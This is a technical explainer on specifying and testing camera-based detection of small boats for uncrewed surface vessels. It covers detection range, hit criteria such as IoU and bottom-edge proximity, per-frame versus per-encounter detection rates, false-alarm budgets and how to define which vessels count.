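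The network's design also affects how far away it can detect a vessel. Most image-processing networks shrink (downsample) the picture in stages, so that later stages can take in more of the scene at once. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of perception for ships and boats, warns that deep downsampling can weaken or remove information about small objects. The earlier stages keep fine detail, but water texture, bright reflections and noise from rain and fog easily disturb them. The main part of one network that won a contest in 2026 produces a single set of features for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. The open boat at 810 m, 8 pixels wide and 4 high, would fill about an eighth of such a block, and the rest would be water.

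Many systems shrink the image before it reaches the network, because a small image takes less computing. The 2026 contest for detectors on low-power hardware used images of 768 by 384 pixels. If the developer in the example reduced the camera's 3,840 pixels to 768, the open boat at 810 m would be 1.6 pixels wide instead of 8. It would not reach 8 pixels until it was 162 m away, 9 seconds before the collision. Pixels on target must therefore be counted in the image that the network receives. The developer can keep the full resolution by cutting the image into tiles and processing each one, or can fit a longer lens. A lens that covers 30 degrees instead of 60 slightly more than doubles the boat's size in the image, but leaves more of the sea unwatched.

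### Benchmark results by size and distance

The only way to find the reliable range is to measure it. The most useful public results come from the Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) workshop's contests, whose organisers score competing detectors on the same images. These results don't give a reliable range for a 5 m boat, but they show how much detecting small objects depends on the method.

The 2026 thermal contest is closest to the example. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes its thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, 704 for training and 381 for testing. Objects below 32 by 32 pixels made up 63.4% of the labels, and navigational objects had a median size of 8.3 by 18.6 pixels. The winning entry reached an average precision of 0.83 and the organisers' standard detector reached 0.63, with a box counted as correct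 if its overlap with the label (IoU) was at least 0.5. Small objects remained the main difficulty for every entry, and the teams found that processing the images at higher resolution helped most.

The 0.83 result does not show what a boat could achieve. The winning team combined six models and needed two to three minutes per image on a powerful processor, and the two boats in the example would have met by then. The standard detector handled about 32 images per second. The winners also generated their own labels for the test images and trained on them, but a boat cannot train on a scene it has not yet encountered.

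The size categories are also too coarse for the example. Every object with an area below 1,024 square pixels counts as "small". Seen bow-on, the open boat covers about 34 square pixels at 810 m and stays in this category until about 147 m, so a single score for small objects would cover nearly the whole approach. The score may also be too strict at long range. If a detector places an 8 by 4 pixel box one pixel too far to the right and one pixel too low, the overlap falls to 0.49 and the detection counts as wrong. At 810 m, one pixel corresponds to 24 cm, so this error makes no difference to avoiding the boat.

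Another set of contests uses LaRS, a collection of images taken from the viewpoint of a small boat, and counts obstacles such as boats, buoys and swimmers as found or missed. In 2025 the best entry found 88.0% of them, and 81.6% of its detections were correct (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*, 2025). The entries differed most on small obstacles. The runner-up produced the fewest false alarms among small objects but found only 79.8% of all obstacles. Raising a detector's confidence threshold has a similar effect, reducing false alarms but increasing misses.

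The 2026 contest on low-power hardware used the same scoring rules. Its winner found 69.7% of the obstacles, and 62.6% of its reports were correct. The two winners are different networks, so the smaller image can't account for the whole drop, but an uncrewed boat is more likely to carry low-power equipment. In a separate LaRS contest that year, in which entrants also had to label every part of the scene, detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

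Results by size in pixels still don't translate directly into distance. With the example camera, an object 20 pixels wide could be a 60 cm buoy at 100 m or a 12 m fishing boat at 2 km. At 20 knots, the buoy is 10 seconds away and the fishing boat is over three minutes away. Missing the buoy would be far more dangerous, but both misses would lower the same bar in a chart of detection by pixel size.

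Results by distance are rarer because they require the true distance to every object. For a contest on buoys in 2025, the MaCVi organisers calculated it from the boat's satellite position and the buoys' positions on a nautical chart. They deliberately included buoys that were distant and barely visible. The winner's average precision was 0.742, and the organisers plotted results for every 100 m of distance. The plot shows how closely the reported boxes fitted the buoys, but a detector can closely fit the buoys it finds and still miss many others. To work out the reliable range, an assessor would need the number of objects present and the number found in each 100 m band. The organisers already have the distances needed to calculate these numbers, and doing so would make the contest much more useful for assurance cases.

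### "Detects at 810 m" and "has detected by 810 m"

The wording of the distance clause changes what is being claimed. "Detects at 810 m" describes how the detector performs when the boat is 810 m away. A tester could anchor the open boat at that distance, record a thousand images and count those in which the detector reports it. "Has detected by 810 m" describes an approach, and is true if the system has found the boat at any point before the distance falls to 810 m.

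The manoeuvre depends on the second statement. The two boats take about 10.5 seconds to close from 1,000 m to 810 m, and a camera that takes 10 images per second records about 105 images in that time. A detector that misses the boat in half the images at 810 m could still have found it well before then. If a detection needs several images to confirm it, the boats get closer while those images are taken. If confirmation takes 3 seconds, the first report has to come by 864 m. The section "Detection rate: what is counted and over what period" discusses how many reports should count as confirmation.

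Lawson and Johnson allowed for time in a similar way for human observers. They multiplied the probability for unlimited time by 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time spent looking and τ is the average time to find the target. If τ is 5 seconds, an observer looking for the same boat at the same distance reaches 18% of the unlimited-time probability after one second and 88% after 10.5 seconds.

A detector could also pass a test on boats at 810 m but fail to detect a boat before it comes that close. If the open boat comes out from behind a headland at 500 m, no system can have detected it by 810 m. About 28 seconds then remain before the collision, and the manoeuvre alone takes 30. The clause therefore has to apply only to boats that are in plain view from further out, at least 1,000 m in the example, and the developer needs another rule, such as a speed limit near headlands, for those that are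 not. The system could also lose the boat after detecting it. The software needs to follow the boat through the next 45 seconds, so the specification should require it to keep the boat in view or at least retain its last known course.

To test the clause, the assessor has to run whole approaches that start well outside 810 m. A United Nations regulation takes a similar approach to systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires a minimum range of view and calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists, near the edges of that range (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). A detector that detects the smallest target at the greatest required distance will probably handle easier cases, though this isn't guaranteed for a learned detector.

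Testers also have to measure the 810 m. Hoss and colleagues treat reference data, or independent knowledge of what was really there, as an essential part of a perception test. The system's own estimate of distance is a poor substitute if it comes from a single camera. In *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025) trained detectors to estimate the distance to each object from its appearance, and checked them on 1,000 images taken from boats off the American east coast. For objects between 400 and 500 m away, the average error was 75 to 78 m for boats and 129 to 134 m for buoys, depending on the detector. The errors grew with distance, and the experiment stopped at 500 m.

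An error of 75 m equals about 4 seconds of travel at the example's closing speed. A system could log a pass for confirming the boat at 810 m when the true distance was 735 m. Training the detector to estimate distance better may not solve this. When Kiefer and colleagues gave distance more weight in training, the average distance error fell from 19.7 to 9.8 m, but the mean average precision of detection also fell, from 89.5% to 72.1%. For a trial, it is simpler to put a satellite receiver on each boat and compare the two logs afterwards.

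We can now replace the statement that the system detects small vessels with the first clause of the example's specification: when a 5 m open boat approaches head-on in plain view, the system has confirmed the boat by the time it is 810 m away.

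## Detection rate: what is counted and over what period

The first clause of the example's specification seems to require the system to confirm the open boat on every approach. No camera and detector will do that, so the specification has to state how often the system must succeed. This rate is a fraction, and both its numerator and denominator need definitions. The numerator counts successes, which requires a rule for when a box in an image counts as having found the boat. The denominator can count images or whole approaches, and the same detector can score very differently on the two.

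### What counts as a hit

To score a detector, a person draws a box around every boat in the test images, and software compares the detector's boxes with the drawn ones. The two almost never match exactly, so most tests count a detector's box as a hit if its intersection over union (IoU) with the drawn box is above 0.5.

Different errors can produce the same IoU. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both dimensions scores 0.5, and so does a box of the right size that is shifted by 18% in both dimensions. IoU therefore penalises errors in position more than errors in size, which may not suit every use. Even trained people find it hard to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.7 by eye.

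At sea there is a more serious objection. Prasad, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?*, argue that collision avoidance depends above all on the lower edge of the box. A single camera can estimate distance from the line where the hull meets the water, because that line lies closer to the horizon the farther away the boat is. On a flat sea,

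R = f × h / y

where f is the focal length in pixels, h the height of the camera above the water and y the number of pixels from the horizon down to the waterline. If the camera in the example is 3 m above the water, the open boat's waterline at 810 m is about 12 pixels below the horizon. The boat's hull stands 1 m high, and each of these three boxes around it has an IoU of 0.5:

| What the box covers | IoU | Distance it implies (m) |
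|---|---|---|
| Only the lower half of the boat | 0.5 | 810 |
| Only the upper half of the boat | 0.5 | 972 |
| The boat and an equal area of water below it | 0.5 | 608 |

The first box gives the exact distance. The second places the boat 162 m too far away, which is 9 seconds of travel at the closing speed. Prasad and colleagues prefer slightly underestimating the distance to overestimating it, but they also reject boxes that reach far below the hull.

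*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), an analysis of how errors in detecting people affect collisions, instead calculates position errors directly from IoU, on the grounds that the camera's geometry is linear. This is reasonable for sideways errors at a known distance but doesn't work for distance along the surface of the sea. There, a one-pixel error in the lower edge shifts the estimate by 1 m at 100 m but by 60 to 70 m at 810 m.

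Prasad and colleagues propose two replacements for IoU, which they call bottom edge proximity. The more useful one is

BEP₂ = X₂ × Y₂, with X₂ = x_b / (x_a + x_b) and Y₂ = 1 − Δy / y_GT

Here x_b is the part of the boat's true width that the box covers, x_a is the part it leaves out, Δy is the vertical gap between the two lower edges, and y_GT is the boat's true height. A tester can set separate thresholds for X₂ and Y₂. The other measure, BEP₁, also penalises a box for being too wide. BEP₂ omits this penalty because detectors often include a boat's wake in the box, and overestimating a boat's width is a safe mistake.

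Prasad and colleagues sketched ten detections and judged which would be acceptable for collision avoidance. IoU matched their judgments in three cases, BEP₁ in six and BEP₂ in all ten. This is weak evidence for BEP₂, because the same people drew the cases, judged them and chose the thresholds (about 0.7 for width and 0.75 for the lower edge).

In a more informative test on real video, they ran an early neural network detector on 34 videos of shipping, recorded by fixed cameras on the shore in Singapore. It found 41% of the vessels when a hit required an IoU of 0.5, and 18% when it required 0.7. Under BEP₂ it found 49% with a lower-edge threshold of 0.6 and 38% with 0.75. The detections were the same each time, so the rate ranged from 18% to 49% only because the definition of a hit changed. The network is old, and its training images came from the same videos, so none of these figures indicates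 how well a modern detector would do.

The example can use BEP₂ with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.75. A hit is then a box that covers at least 70% of the boat's width and whose lower edge is within 25 cm of the waterline, a quarter of the hull's height. At 810 m this allows an error of one pixel and limits the distance error to about 9%. A box one pixel too low and one pixel too far to the right would count, although it just fails the IoU test. BEP₂ alone would also accept a box as wide as the whole picture, so the specification should cap the width, perhaps at three times the boat's. Boats that partly hide one another are harder to score. If a detector draws one box around a ship and the kayak in front of it, it has in effect missed the kayak, and Prasad and colleagues concede that scoring such cases properly is an open problem.

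### Recall, precision and the threshold in use

Once testers have a rule for hits, they can count true positives (TP, boats that the detector found), false negatives (FN, boats that it missed) and false positives (FP, boxes with no boat in them). Recall and precision then have simple formulas:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If a boat appears in each of 1,000 images, and the detector detects it in 940 and also draws 235 boxes around waves, its recall is 94% and its precision is 80%. Recall over images is the per-frame detection rate.

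Accuracy, the share of images for which the detector gives the right answer, is nearly useless for rare objects. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if only 1% of inputs contain the object, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. On open water, where objects may appear in even fewer images, a detector that never reported anything could be more accurate still.

Recall treats every miss alike. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a road scene with four vehicles, two of which the detector finds. Recall is 50% whichever two they are, even if one of the missed vehicles is about to hit the car. The paper's proposed remedy is to rank objects by their risk of collision and calculate recall separately for each rank, starting with those that pose an imminent risk. Similarly, in a harbour with nine moored boats and one approaching head-on, a detector could miss only the approaching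 boat and still have a recall of 90%. The example's specification avoids this problem by counting only boats on a head-on approach.

Recall and precision both change with the confidence threshold, and average precision (AP) combines them over many thresholds. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold, counting down from the strictest. Each precision is weighted by how much recall grew since the threshold before. Two invented detectors, each tested at three thresholds, show what this can hide:

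| Threshold | Detector A: recall / precision | Detector B: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% / 100% | 60% / 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% / 90% | 90% / 80% |
| 0.3 | 90% / 60% | 95% / 40% |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Detectors A and B have the same average precision. At a threshold of 0.5, A misses 30 of every 100 boats and B misses 10, but B also produces about 22 false boxes for every 100 boats, against 8 for A. Which detector is better for use on a boat depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and average precision does not account for this.

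Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that a claim in an assurance case concerns one detector at one threshold, so the recall and precision at that threshold are more relevant than any average. The developer should choose the threshold before the test and keep it fixed. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) follows this practice in testing a safety monitor for detectors of people. It sets the monitor's threshold on one set of images, to give a false positive rate of 5%, then applies it unchanged to other images. Adjusting the threshold for each new set would have produced results for a system that could not be used at sea, where a boat has no labelled images for making the adjustment.

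That experiment counts missed people only in the images that the monitor accepts, which makes sense if the system can do something safe when the monitor rejects an image. The uncrewed boat has no look-out during the moment covered by a rejected image. A specification that allows the software to reject images should either count any boats in those images as missed or require the uncrewed boat to slow down when rejections become frequent.

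### Images and encounters

Suppose a detector reports 95% of the boats in a trial, each in 99% of the images that contain it, and never reports the other 5%, which might all be grey inflatables. If every boat appears in the same number of images, the per-frame detection rate is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. An encounter is one approach, from the first moment the boat could be seen until it is past. The per-encounter detection rate is the share of encounters in which the system confirms the boat before it reaches the required range. In this example, that rate cannot exceed 95%, no matter how many images the camera takes.

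The 94% figure alone does not reveal that the system never detects the grey inflatables. The example's camera takes about 105 images while the boats close from 1,000 m to 810 m. If each image gave an independent 94% chance of detection, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.06¹⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* assumes this independence and sets the probability of detection in each image equal to recall, so the average number of images needed for a first detection is 1/recall. At 94% that is 1.06 images, or about a tenth of a second.

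The independence assumption fails because consecutive images are so alike. In the tenth of a second between two images, the boats in the example get 1.8 m closer, and a grey hull against grey water looks almost the same. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that hits and misses are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A camera taking 60 images a second would therefore give the developer six times as many images but little new information about the inflatable.

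Assuming that misses are independent can also cause errors in the opposite direction. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* gives the example of an object that tracking software has followed for some time and to which it assigns a 99.9% probability of existing. The detector normally misses such an object 5% of the time. If it now misses the object three times in a row, the probability falls to 11% if the software treats the misses as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that come in runs. A boat whose software assumed independence might stop tracking a real vessel after a few tenths of a second, perhaps when a wave hid it.

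Some misses are isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases in which a detector finds an object in every image of a sequence except one. The researchers found these cases automatically by searching for images in which the score dropped while the images just before and after scored at least 0.5. Such misses lower the per-frame rate but hardly affect an encounter, because the system processes another image a tenth of a second later. A detector that found every boat in 70% of images, with its misses scattered at random, would be safer than the detector that never detects grey inflatables, despite having a much worse per-frame rate.

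Tracking researchers have measures that separate these cases. Bloomfield and colleagues list "mostly tracked" objects, which the system follows for more than 80% of the time they are in view, and "mostly lost" objects, which it follows for less than 20%. In the trial with the grey inflatables, 95% of the boats would be mostly tracked and 5% mostly lost, which shows a problem that is not visible in the 94% figure. They also list identity switches, in which the software mistakes an object it is already tracking for a new one. The example's software needs 10 seconds of position measurements to determine that an object is on a collision course, so a switch after 8 seconds might make it start again.

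However, neither "mostly tracked" nor "mostly lost" takes account of distance. If the system first detects a boat at 400 m and follows it closely from then on, it may track the boat for much of the encounter, but it has detected the boat too late for the planned manoeuvre. The per-encounter rate in the specification must count this as a miss.

### False alarms and their denominator

The system needs a rule for when a series of hits confirms a boat. The rule can allow some misses, like the radar standard's 8 scans in 10. In the example, suppose the system confirms a boat after reporting it in at least 15 of 30 consecutive images, which cover 3 seconds.

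A looser rule finds more boats, but it also confirms more things that aren't there. The following table compares a real boat that the detector reports in 60% of images with a breaking crest that it reports in 20%. It gives the chance of confirmation within one 3-second window if the images were independent:

| Hits required in 30 images | Boat confirmed | Crest confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 74% |
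| 15 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 25 | 0.6% | practically never |

False reports, like missed boats, are not independent from one image to the next, so the middle row may be less favourable than it looks. A patch of sunlight on the water may look like a hull for several seconds. If the detector reports it in 20 consecutive images, the rule of 15 in 30 confirms it as a vessel. Only a trial at sea can show how often this happens.

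The result of that trial depends heavily on what the false alarms are divided by. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 images is 3.6 false alarms an hour. At 60 images a second, it would be 21.6. The boat's operator therefore needs to know the frame rate to interpret a rate per image.

Precision has a different drawback as a measure of false alarms, because it depends on the traffic, and a developer could raise it just by testing in busier water. If the system raises one false alarm an hour in a harbour where it correctly reports 99 vessels an hour, its precision is 99%. Offshore, where it might correctly report one vessel in ten hours, the same false alarm rate gives a precision of about 9%.

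For the example, false alarms per hour under way is the most useful measure. It should count confirmed objects rather than boxes, because a patch of sunlight that produces 20 boxes leads to only one needless turn. The trial must also include many hours with no boats in sight. Image collections tend to leave out these periods because there is nothing to label.

When there is a false alarm, the uncrewed boat turns 30 degrees for an object that doesn't exist, spends at least half a minute on the manoeuvre and then returns to its course. This wastes a little fuel in open water, but in a channel it may take the boat towards a real vessel, whose crew cannot see any reason for the turn and may respond badly. An owner whose boat keeps swerving will also be tempted to raise the confidence threshold, and the boat will then miss more vessels than it did in the tests.

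At the other extreme, a system can avoid collisions by stopping so often that it is useless. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures for systems that fall back on a safe action, such as stopping, when they are unsure. The first is the share of inputs that the system gets wrong with confidence, and the second is the share it gets right with confidence. A system that is never confident gets a perfect score of zero on the first measure, but a boat relying on it would never move. The specification therefore needs to limit both missed boats and false alarms, and the system must meet both limits at the same threshold and with the same confirmation rule.

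### From a safety target to a detection rate

Nothing so far determines how high the detection rate must be. Aviation engineers usually start with an acceptable frequency of dangerous events and derive the requirements for each component from it. Pai (2025), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs at airports. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the scene ahead, and the system alerts the pilots if they are about to enter a prohibited area.

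The derivation goes as follows:

1. Pai rates a faulty alert as a minor hazard, because the pilots are looking out for the signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows a minor hazard a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of components combine to cause a hazard, gives signs missed by the network a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
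3. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign.
4. It confirms the sign if the network reports it in at least 6 of them, in any order. Seven misses therefore mean a missed sign.
5. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of at least seven misses is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124.

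6. Pai rounds p down to 0.1 for a margin. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 90% in testing.

The count of 12 images comes from an earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues, and it is consistent with the published figures. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 m. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 m in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for 12 images at 10 a second.

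If the network fails on one image in ten (p = 0.1), the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000 that the system misses a sign. This improvement comes entirely from assuming that the images are independent.

Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated sequence. The network has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same image, and it responds to similar images in similar ways. He defends the assumption of random behaviour on two grounds. First, random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong, so requirements derived from it are the minimum tolerable. Second, he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and a developer must verify them with real, correlated sequences.

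The defence based on random behaviour doesn't hold for the per-image requirement. Suppose the network detects 95% of signs in 99% of their images and never detects the other 5%, as with the detector and the grey inflatables. It misses signs in about 6% of images, which is within Pai's per-image limit of 10%, but it misses 5% of signs, which is 250 times his limit for signs. A less extreme pattern also exceeds that limit. If one sign in a hundred is faded, and the network misses faded signs in 70% of images and other signs in 5%, the miss rate per image is again about 6%, but the system fails to confirm about 9 signs in 1,000, or 44 times the limit for signs.

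The defence based on verification is sound, but it makes the derived 90% recall only a design target. The developer can use it to judge roughly how good the network should be before anyone tests complete approaches, but it can't replace those tests. Pai keeps the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation as a separate requirement, and both of these networks would fail a test against it. Under that limit, no more than one sign in 5,000 may be of a kind that the network never detects, however well it detects the rest.

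Pai also calculates that the developer needs 26,393 independent test images. If each approach supplies 12 images, about 2,200 approaches would provide this many, but the images would not be independent. Testing only 2,200 approaches would probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in 5,000. The section "Testing the conditions in combination" gives the number of encounters needed to show a given rate.

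The derivation also leaves out false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing in the scene could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and admits that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic. At an airport, where signs are standard, the assumption may be tolerable as a first step. At sea, waves, birds and sunlight all produce false detections. A developer following the same steps there could meet the limit on missed boats by loosening the confirmation rule, and end up with a system that repeatedly swerves to avoid boats that aren't there.

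Engineers also disagree about whether a neural network belongs in a fault tree as a single item with one probability of failure, which is how Pai enters it. Jungbauer, of the naval manufacturer TKMS Atlas Elektronik, considers the opacity of neural networks a critical limitation here because engineers can't name the specific causes of a failure. He proposes methods that reveal what a network bases its decisions on, for example whether it recognises a ship by its hull or by the texture of the water. Such methods could help a developer find out why the system misses the grey inflatables, but they don't measure how often it misses them.

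*The missing link* (2021) offers a template for an argument that connects system and component through "hazardous misperception patterns", the perception errors that can lead to harm. This suits boats better than a rate per image. In the example, the pattern would be that the open boat reaches 810 m without the system ever confirming it. A tester can count how often this happens without assuming anything about how the individual misses are related.

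### A rate for the uncrewed boat

We can check a proposed rate for the example with the same reasoning. Suppose the uncrewed boat meets 200 small boats a year on a head-on collision course. If it confirms 95% of them in time, it misses ten a year. If the person steering the other boat turns away in 99 of 100 such cases, and a late detection does not help, the result is one collision every ten years. The owner of fifty such boats would expect five collisions a year and would need a higher detection rate, fewer encounters or a second sensor. By comparison, Pai's limit for missed signs, a minor hazard, corresponds to a rate of 99.98%.

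Adding a second sensor would reduce the number of missed boats, but how much depends on whether the two sensors fail independently. If radar also missed 5% of the boats, independently of the camera, both would miss only 0.25%. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly calculate that if five sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 99.1% of the time. They stress that such figures require evidence that the sensors fail independently, and rain, for instance, can affect several at once. A low wooden boat among steep waves is hard for both radar and camera to detect, so the true figure for the pair would be between 0.25% and 5%.

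We use 95% for the invented example, but the assurance case must justify the figure with real numbers for traffic and for how other crews behave. With the second clause added, the specification now reads: when a 5 m open boat approaches head-on in plain view, the system confirms the boat by the time it is 810 m away in at least 95% of encounters, and the system raises at most one false alarm per hour under way.

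## Which vessels count: size, shape and colour

The example's specification so far covers only a 5 m open boat. The uncrewed boat will also meet kayaks, inflatables, yachts and some objects that may no longer count as boats. Careful people could disagree about whether each of the seven objects below is a small vessel. Their sizes are invented but typical. The last column gives each object's size in the example camera's image when it points straight at the camera from 810 m.

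| Object | Length (m) | Width × height seen end-on (m) | Pixels at 810 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak with a paddler | 4.5 | 0.6 × 0.9 | 2 × 4 |
| Person standing on a paddleboard | 3.2 | 0.8 × 1.8 | 3 × 7 |
| Half-sunk dinghy | 4 | 1.4 × 0.2 | 6 × 1 |
| Raft of oil drums | 2.4 | 2.4 × 0.4 | 10 × 2 |
| Open boat under tow | 6 | 2.2 × 1.0 | 9 × 4 |
| Grey inflatable | 4 | 1.8 × 0.5 | 7 × 2 |
| Yacht with its sails down | 9 | 3.0 × 1.0, plus a mast | 12 × 4 |

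Vessels under COLREG include any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". That covers the kayak and the yacht. A dinghy full of water may or may not count, depending on whether it can still carry someone. The raft is a vessel if somebody built it to cross a bay and debris if it broke loose from a jetty, but its drums look the same on camera in both cases.

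Legal length limits are more precise but no more helpful here. COLREG lets a power-driven vessel under 7 m show a single white light at night if it can't exceed 7 knots, and it forbids vessels under 20 m from impeding ships that can navigate only inside a narrow channel. The European Union defines small-scale fishing vessels as those under 12 m that do not tow their gear, as Chiappini, Galdelli and colleagues explain in *Multi-Source Remote Sensing for Maritime Security*. All seven objects are shorter than 12 m. The fisheries rule also depends on equipment that may be out of sight, since a 10 m boat that sets pots would no longer belong to the class if it dragged a net along the seabed.

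Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how unclear a definition is by how often labellers disagree, which a developer can do before training anything. If five people label the same 200 pictures and disagree on more than a third of the paddleboards but none of the inflatables, the wording about boards needs work. The labels will need checking in any case. For *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a professional company labelled 4,006 images pixel by pixel. The researchers then inspected the labels of individual objects and corrected about 3,600 errors.

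### Size: length, height and visible area

A boat's length alone is a poor guide to how hard the boat is to see. Length is easy to measure and is listed in most boats' papers, but the camera records an outline, whose area depends on the angle of view. The 9 m yacht seen bow-on shows about 3 square metres of hull, less than the 5 m open boat seen side-on, which shows about 5.

Visible area is closer to what the camera receives, but it can also mislead. If the yacht's mast is 12 m high and 15 cm thick, it adds 1.8 square metres, more than half the hull's area. At 810 m the mast is 0.6 pixels wide, so each pixel mixes it with the sky behind, and the mast may contribute almost nothing to detection.

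Height above the water is useful alongside length because it is the same from every side. For a small boat seen from far away, it is usually also the smaller dimension, and so the first to become too small for the detector. But it changes with load. Four adults push an inflatable a few centimetres deeper into the water, but their heads and shoulders add most of a metre above the tubes. The specification should state whether the height includes people. If it covers only the hull, the hardest case within the claim is a boat drifting with nobody visible, and a test crew should lie down or stay out of the boat.

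### Colour: contrast with the sea and sky

Developers can specify paint exactly, by a colour code or by the share of light it reflects. Neither tells them whether a camera will pick out the hull, which depends on how the hull differs from whatever is behind it. A common measure is the contrast

C = (L_o − L_b) / L_b

where L_o is the luminance of the object and L_b that of the background, both in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). A contrast of zero means that the two are equally bright, and a negative value means that the object is darker.

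Take two matt hulls, a white one that reflects 80% of the light and a grey one that reflects 20%. If the side facing the camera receives 5,000 lux, their luminances are about 1,270 and 320 cd/m². Three invented backgrounds then give:

| Background | Luminance (cd/m²) | Contrast of white hull | Contrast of grey hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sea | 300 | +3.2 | +0.06 |
| Pale sea reflecting a bright sky | 1,250 | +0.02 | −0.75 |
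| Sun glitter | 10,000 | −0.87 | −0.97 |

A grey hull is harder to see than a white one against a dark sea, and the reverse is true against a pale sea. In front of sun glitter, both hulls appear as dark silhouettes and their colour hardly matters. Because the effect of colour depends on light and background, a colour requirement that doesn't specify them can't be tested. One of IMO's drafts for night-vision equipment avoided this problem by limiting the contrast instead.

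The background also depends on the heights of the boat and the camera. From a camera 3 m above a flat sea, anything lower than 3 m appears entirely against water. If the open boat is 810 m away, its hull hides the sea from there to about 1,215 m. Only taller objects, such as the yacht's mast, show against the sky. A developer who photographs test boats from a beach with the camera at knee height will get many pictures of hulls against the sky, a view that the uncrewed boat will rarely have.

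Brightness contrast doesn't capture everything that makes a vessel visible. An orange hull can match the sea's brightness and still stand out, because the camera also records colour. Colour-difference scales can measure this, but the sea's colour also changes with the light, so the result still holds for only one background. Averaging over the whole hull also hides patterns. A grey boat with a white stripe may have an average contrast near zero, although the stripe is easy to see.

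### Shape: lists of types

Shape has no agreed unit. An engineer can measure simple ratios, such as length to height or how much of its bounding box an outline fills, but a kayak and a floating log may have similar values for both. Developers therefore usually replace shape with a list of types. Žust and colleagues divide moving obstacles into boats, row boats, paddle boards, buoys, swimmers, animals, floats and "other". A collection from Chinese inland waters has separate classes for ships, boats, vessels and kayaks. Chiappini and colleagues, who look for fishing boats in satellite images, label everything "vessel". Only the Chinese collection has a class for kayaks, and none of the three has one for inflatables or for yachts with their sails down.

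Results from LaRS suggest that a detection claim shouldn't depend on the system identifying an obstacle's type correctly. Žust and colleagues tested eight networks on outlining each obstacle and naming its type. They measured recognition quality, which is the number of correct matches divided by the sum of that number and half of all misses and false reports. The best network scored below 30% on moving obstacles, but 44.6% when the scoring ignored the type. It often confused boats, row boats, paddle boards and floats, and tended to label the rarer types as boats or ships. For avoiding a collision, a paddle board reported as a boat is a success, and Žust and colleagues also regard a wrong type as less serious than a miss. The network also often labelled small obstacles such as buoys and swimmers as water, which is more worrying.

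The example's specification can therefore accept a report under any type for which the planned manoeuvre is the same.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Some safety researchers doubt that anyone can define such a class completely. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue this for pedestrians, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that developers specify every safety requirement in full and then check each stage of the design against those requirements. For a yes-or-no pedestrian detector, a full specification would need conditions that are both necessary (every pedestrian meets them) and sufficient (only pedestrians meet them).

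Salay and Czarnecki show how the obvious ways to define a person fail. Being less than 8 feet tall is close to necessary, but a dustbin also meets that condition. Having a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing upright, is close to sufficient, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair. They argue that people learn such categories partly from examples, which is why engineers turned to machine learning.

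A training set can't replace a specification. It holds a finite number of examples, which may not represent other inputs, whereas a specification covers all possible inputs. Salay and Czarnecki found that about half of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one, no longer apply without a specification. Hoss and colleagues report that a perception system that can't be fully specified can't be fully verified either, and its testing remains incomplete.

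The same difficulty arises with boats. All boats float, but so do logs. A definition that requires a hull, an engine and a person aboard would include only boats, but it would miss a drifting dinghy.

When an object class is hard to define, one option is to require something simpler. Salay and Czarnecki point out that "detect obstacles within 10 meters", unlike the same requirement for pedestrians, could be specified precisely and met by conventional software with radar or laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the simpler requirement is also stricter. It is inadequate only where the type of obstacle matters, as when a car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must choose between them.

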